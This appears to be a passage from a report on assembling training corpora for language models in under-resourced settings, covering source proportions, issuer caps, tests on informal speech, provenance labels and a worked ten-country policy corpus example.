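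Rahman also trained a small model on versions of the corpus that each left out one kind of source, then tested how well it recognised names. The model trained on every source scored 19.6 out of 100. The score fell to 12.9 without the books and reports and to 10.3 without Wikipedia, but rose to 21.5 without Afghan news sites. The two drops suggest that a mix of sources helps, but the evidence is weak. Each result comes from a single run with only 100 labelled training sentences, and the model with every source trained for longer than the others.

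Developers also have to decide how much of each source to use. The Brazilian corpus behind *Manacá-1B* (2026), a small language model, is 73% general web text, 24% legal and legislative documents, and 3% Wikipedia. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of openly licensed text, chose its proportions partly by experiment. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each source alone and found that the amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality. The final mix used 77.5 gigabytes of American court decisions once and 58.1 gigabytes of web pages six times, which gave it 4.5 times as much web text as court text. The experiment measured general ability, so it doesn't show which proportions would best represent a population.

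### Tests on unofficial text

A model can improve on official or written text while still handling everyday speech poorly. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) found this gap in a translation system for Nheengatu, an Amazonian language that people mostly speak rather than write. The researchers added about 3,400 pairs of translated sentences, 1,156 of them from speech. Scores on speech rose by 24 to 27 points on a 100-point scale, while scores on written text changed by less than one point. Testing only on written text would have missed both the original weakness and the improvement.

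The test used different speakers from the training data, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising particular voices. But the researchers added the speech and the other new text together, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from speech alone.

Training on the Pashto corpus, by contrast, did not help a model detect offensive social media posts, and the score stayed at about 94 out of 100. Rahman attributes this to the corpus's formal language. The score was already high, which left little room for improvement. Still, the corpus lacked 3,651 of the words in the posts, including slang and informal spellings, despite containing more than a billion words of mostly news and web text.

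### Limits on each issuer

A cap limits how much of a corpus can come from one issuer, such as a ministry or broadcaster. The cap should apply to tokens as well as documents. In the web pages of *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus from German academic websites, eight sites supplied 4.5% of the documents but 33.4% of the tokens. *RefinedGAW* records the source of every document and leaves it to users to apply a cap.

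A cap on each website can also miss organizations that own several. In the Pashto corpus, about a third of the documents came from Azadi Radio and Voice of America, which have separate websites but both belong to the U.S. Agency for Global Media. Copies on other websites are harder to deal with, because Chinese state text had spread far beyond official sites.

In languages with little text, capping each issuer's share can remove most of a corpus. If 600 of 1,000 documents come from one issuer and the rest from many small ones, a 10% cap would keep only 44 of the 600, because the corpus would shrink to 444 documents. Similar concentration is common in *FineWeb2*, where sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia supplied more than half of the documents in 70% of the language and script combinations.

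The closest available test limited the share of text from individual languages rather than individual issuers. In *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on South Africa's 11 official written languages. Afrikaans and English made up 84% of the training text, although only 19% of South Africans speak either at home. When the team limited each to 25%, results generally got worse on the two tests where the model scored clearly above chance. One score for sorting isiXhosa news by topic fell from 78.5 to 68.7.

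A likely reason is that the model had less text to learn from. If the team reached 25% only by removing text, the corpus would have shrunk to less than a third of its size. The experiment shows that a more balanced corpus can produce a worse model, even for speakers of the languages the balancing was meant to help, but it doesn't show that caps on issuers would do the same harm.

### Labels and documentation

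If each document is labeled with its issuer, developers can apply caps and users can see whose account they are reading. A label for state control should use detailed grades, such as State Media Monitor's seven, and include the year.

Source labels can affect a model's answers if the model can see them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and events, and attributed each fact to an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse the preference. The models were older and the sources fictional, so the strength of the effect may differ for newer models and real sources. Still, labelling a document "Ministry of Health" may make a model more likely to accept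 its claims, even if they are wrong. Developers should remove duplicates, because a model may favour a claim that has been widely copied.

A model can also come to depend on tags. Tagging conversational text raised the Nheengatu system's speech score by 2.3 points but lowered its score on legal text by 0.7. Without the tag, the same model's speech score fell sharply to 26. Users won't tag their sentences, so developers should also test such models without tags.

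Documentation for a whole dataset usually takes one of two forms. A datasheet answers standard questions about why and how the dataset was made, what it contains and how people should use it. A data statement focuses on whose language the dataset contains, including the speakers' backgrounds and the setting. De Brito and colleagues recommend both, but they didn't test whether these documents lead developers to better choices.

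In the catalogue by Nwatu and colleagues, the information most often missing is the country that the data represents. This is explicitly identified for fewer than one in five records, while the country that produced the data is identified for 98.2%, mainly because papers list the authors' institutions. The represented country is hard to recover later, so whoever collects the text has to record it at the time.

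### A ten-country policy corpus

Suppose a team wants to build a chatbot that answers questions about health, schools and water policy in ten countries. It aims for 10,000 documents from each country, because users in the smallest country need good answers as much as those in the largest.

| Source type | Documents per country | What it adds | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, ministries and courts | 3,000 | Laws, budgets, official advice | Critics, informal speech, minority languages |
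| Independent news | 3,000 | Reports on how policies work | Rural areas, topics that attract few readers |
| Unions, charities and professional bodies | 2,000 | The experience of affected groups | People without an organisation |
| Local radio, public meetings and forums | 2,000 | Everyday language, local problems | People who don't speak in public or online |

These proportions are a judgement, and others could also be reasonable. The team also limits each issuer to 10% of a country's tokens, so the official text has to come from several institutions. For each document, it records the issuer, source type, degree of state control, date, language and represented country. It also notes whether the country is stated or inferred, and whether the text is a translation.

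Nine countries reach the target. In the tenth, J, the team finds 3,000 official documents, 800 news articles, 200 documents from civil-society groups and no community text. Weighting the three available types by 0.5, 1.875 and 5 would restore the planned balance among them but reduce the effective sample size from 4,000 to about 1,870. If one charity wrote all 200 civil-society documents, it would supply a quarter of J's weighted text, so the team has to check the cap again after weighting.

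Before releasing the corpus or the chatbot, the team runs five checks.

1. Count documents and tokens by country, source type and issuer, after all filtering and weighting.
2. Search the unofficial documents for passages copied from official ones.
3. Ask native speakers to read 100 random documents of each type from each country, check the labels, and note which groups appear and in what roles. Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, argue that numbers alone are not enough to detect whether a dataset erases a group.
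4. Train one model with the official text and one with the same amount of other text in its place, then test both on official and unofficial text from issuers that neither model has seen.
5. Ask the chatbot about disputed policies with and without source labels, and report the results for each country separately.

The results determine what the team can claim.

| The team may claim | The team may not claim |
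|---|---|
| Nine of the ten countries have 10,000 documents each, from four types of source. | The corpus represents the populations of all ten countries. |
| Weighting balances the three types of source available for J. | Weighting makes up for J's missing community text. |
| No identified issuer supplies more than 10% of any country's tokens. | The corpus is free of government influence. |
| The model reached a stated score on new community text from nine countries. | The model understands everyday speech in all ten. |

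The chatbot can still answer questions about J's laws, as long as the team tells users what is missing. If the team later records and transcribes 200 public meetings in J, with the speakers' consent, each transcript would need a weight of 4.2 to reach the planned 20% share. That is a heavy weight for a small sample, but the team would then have some evidence of how people in J talk about these policies.
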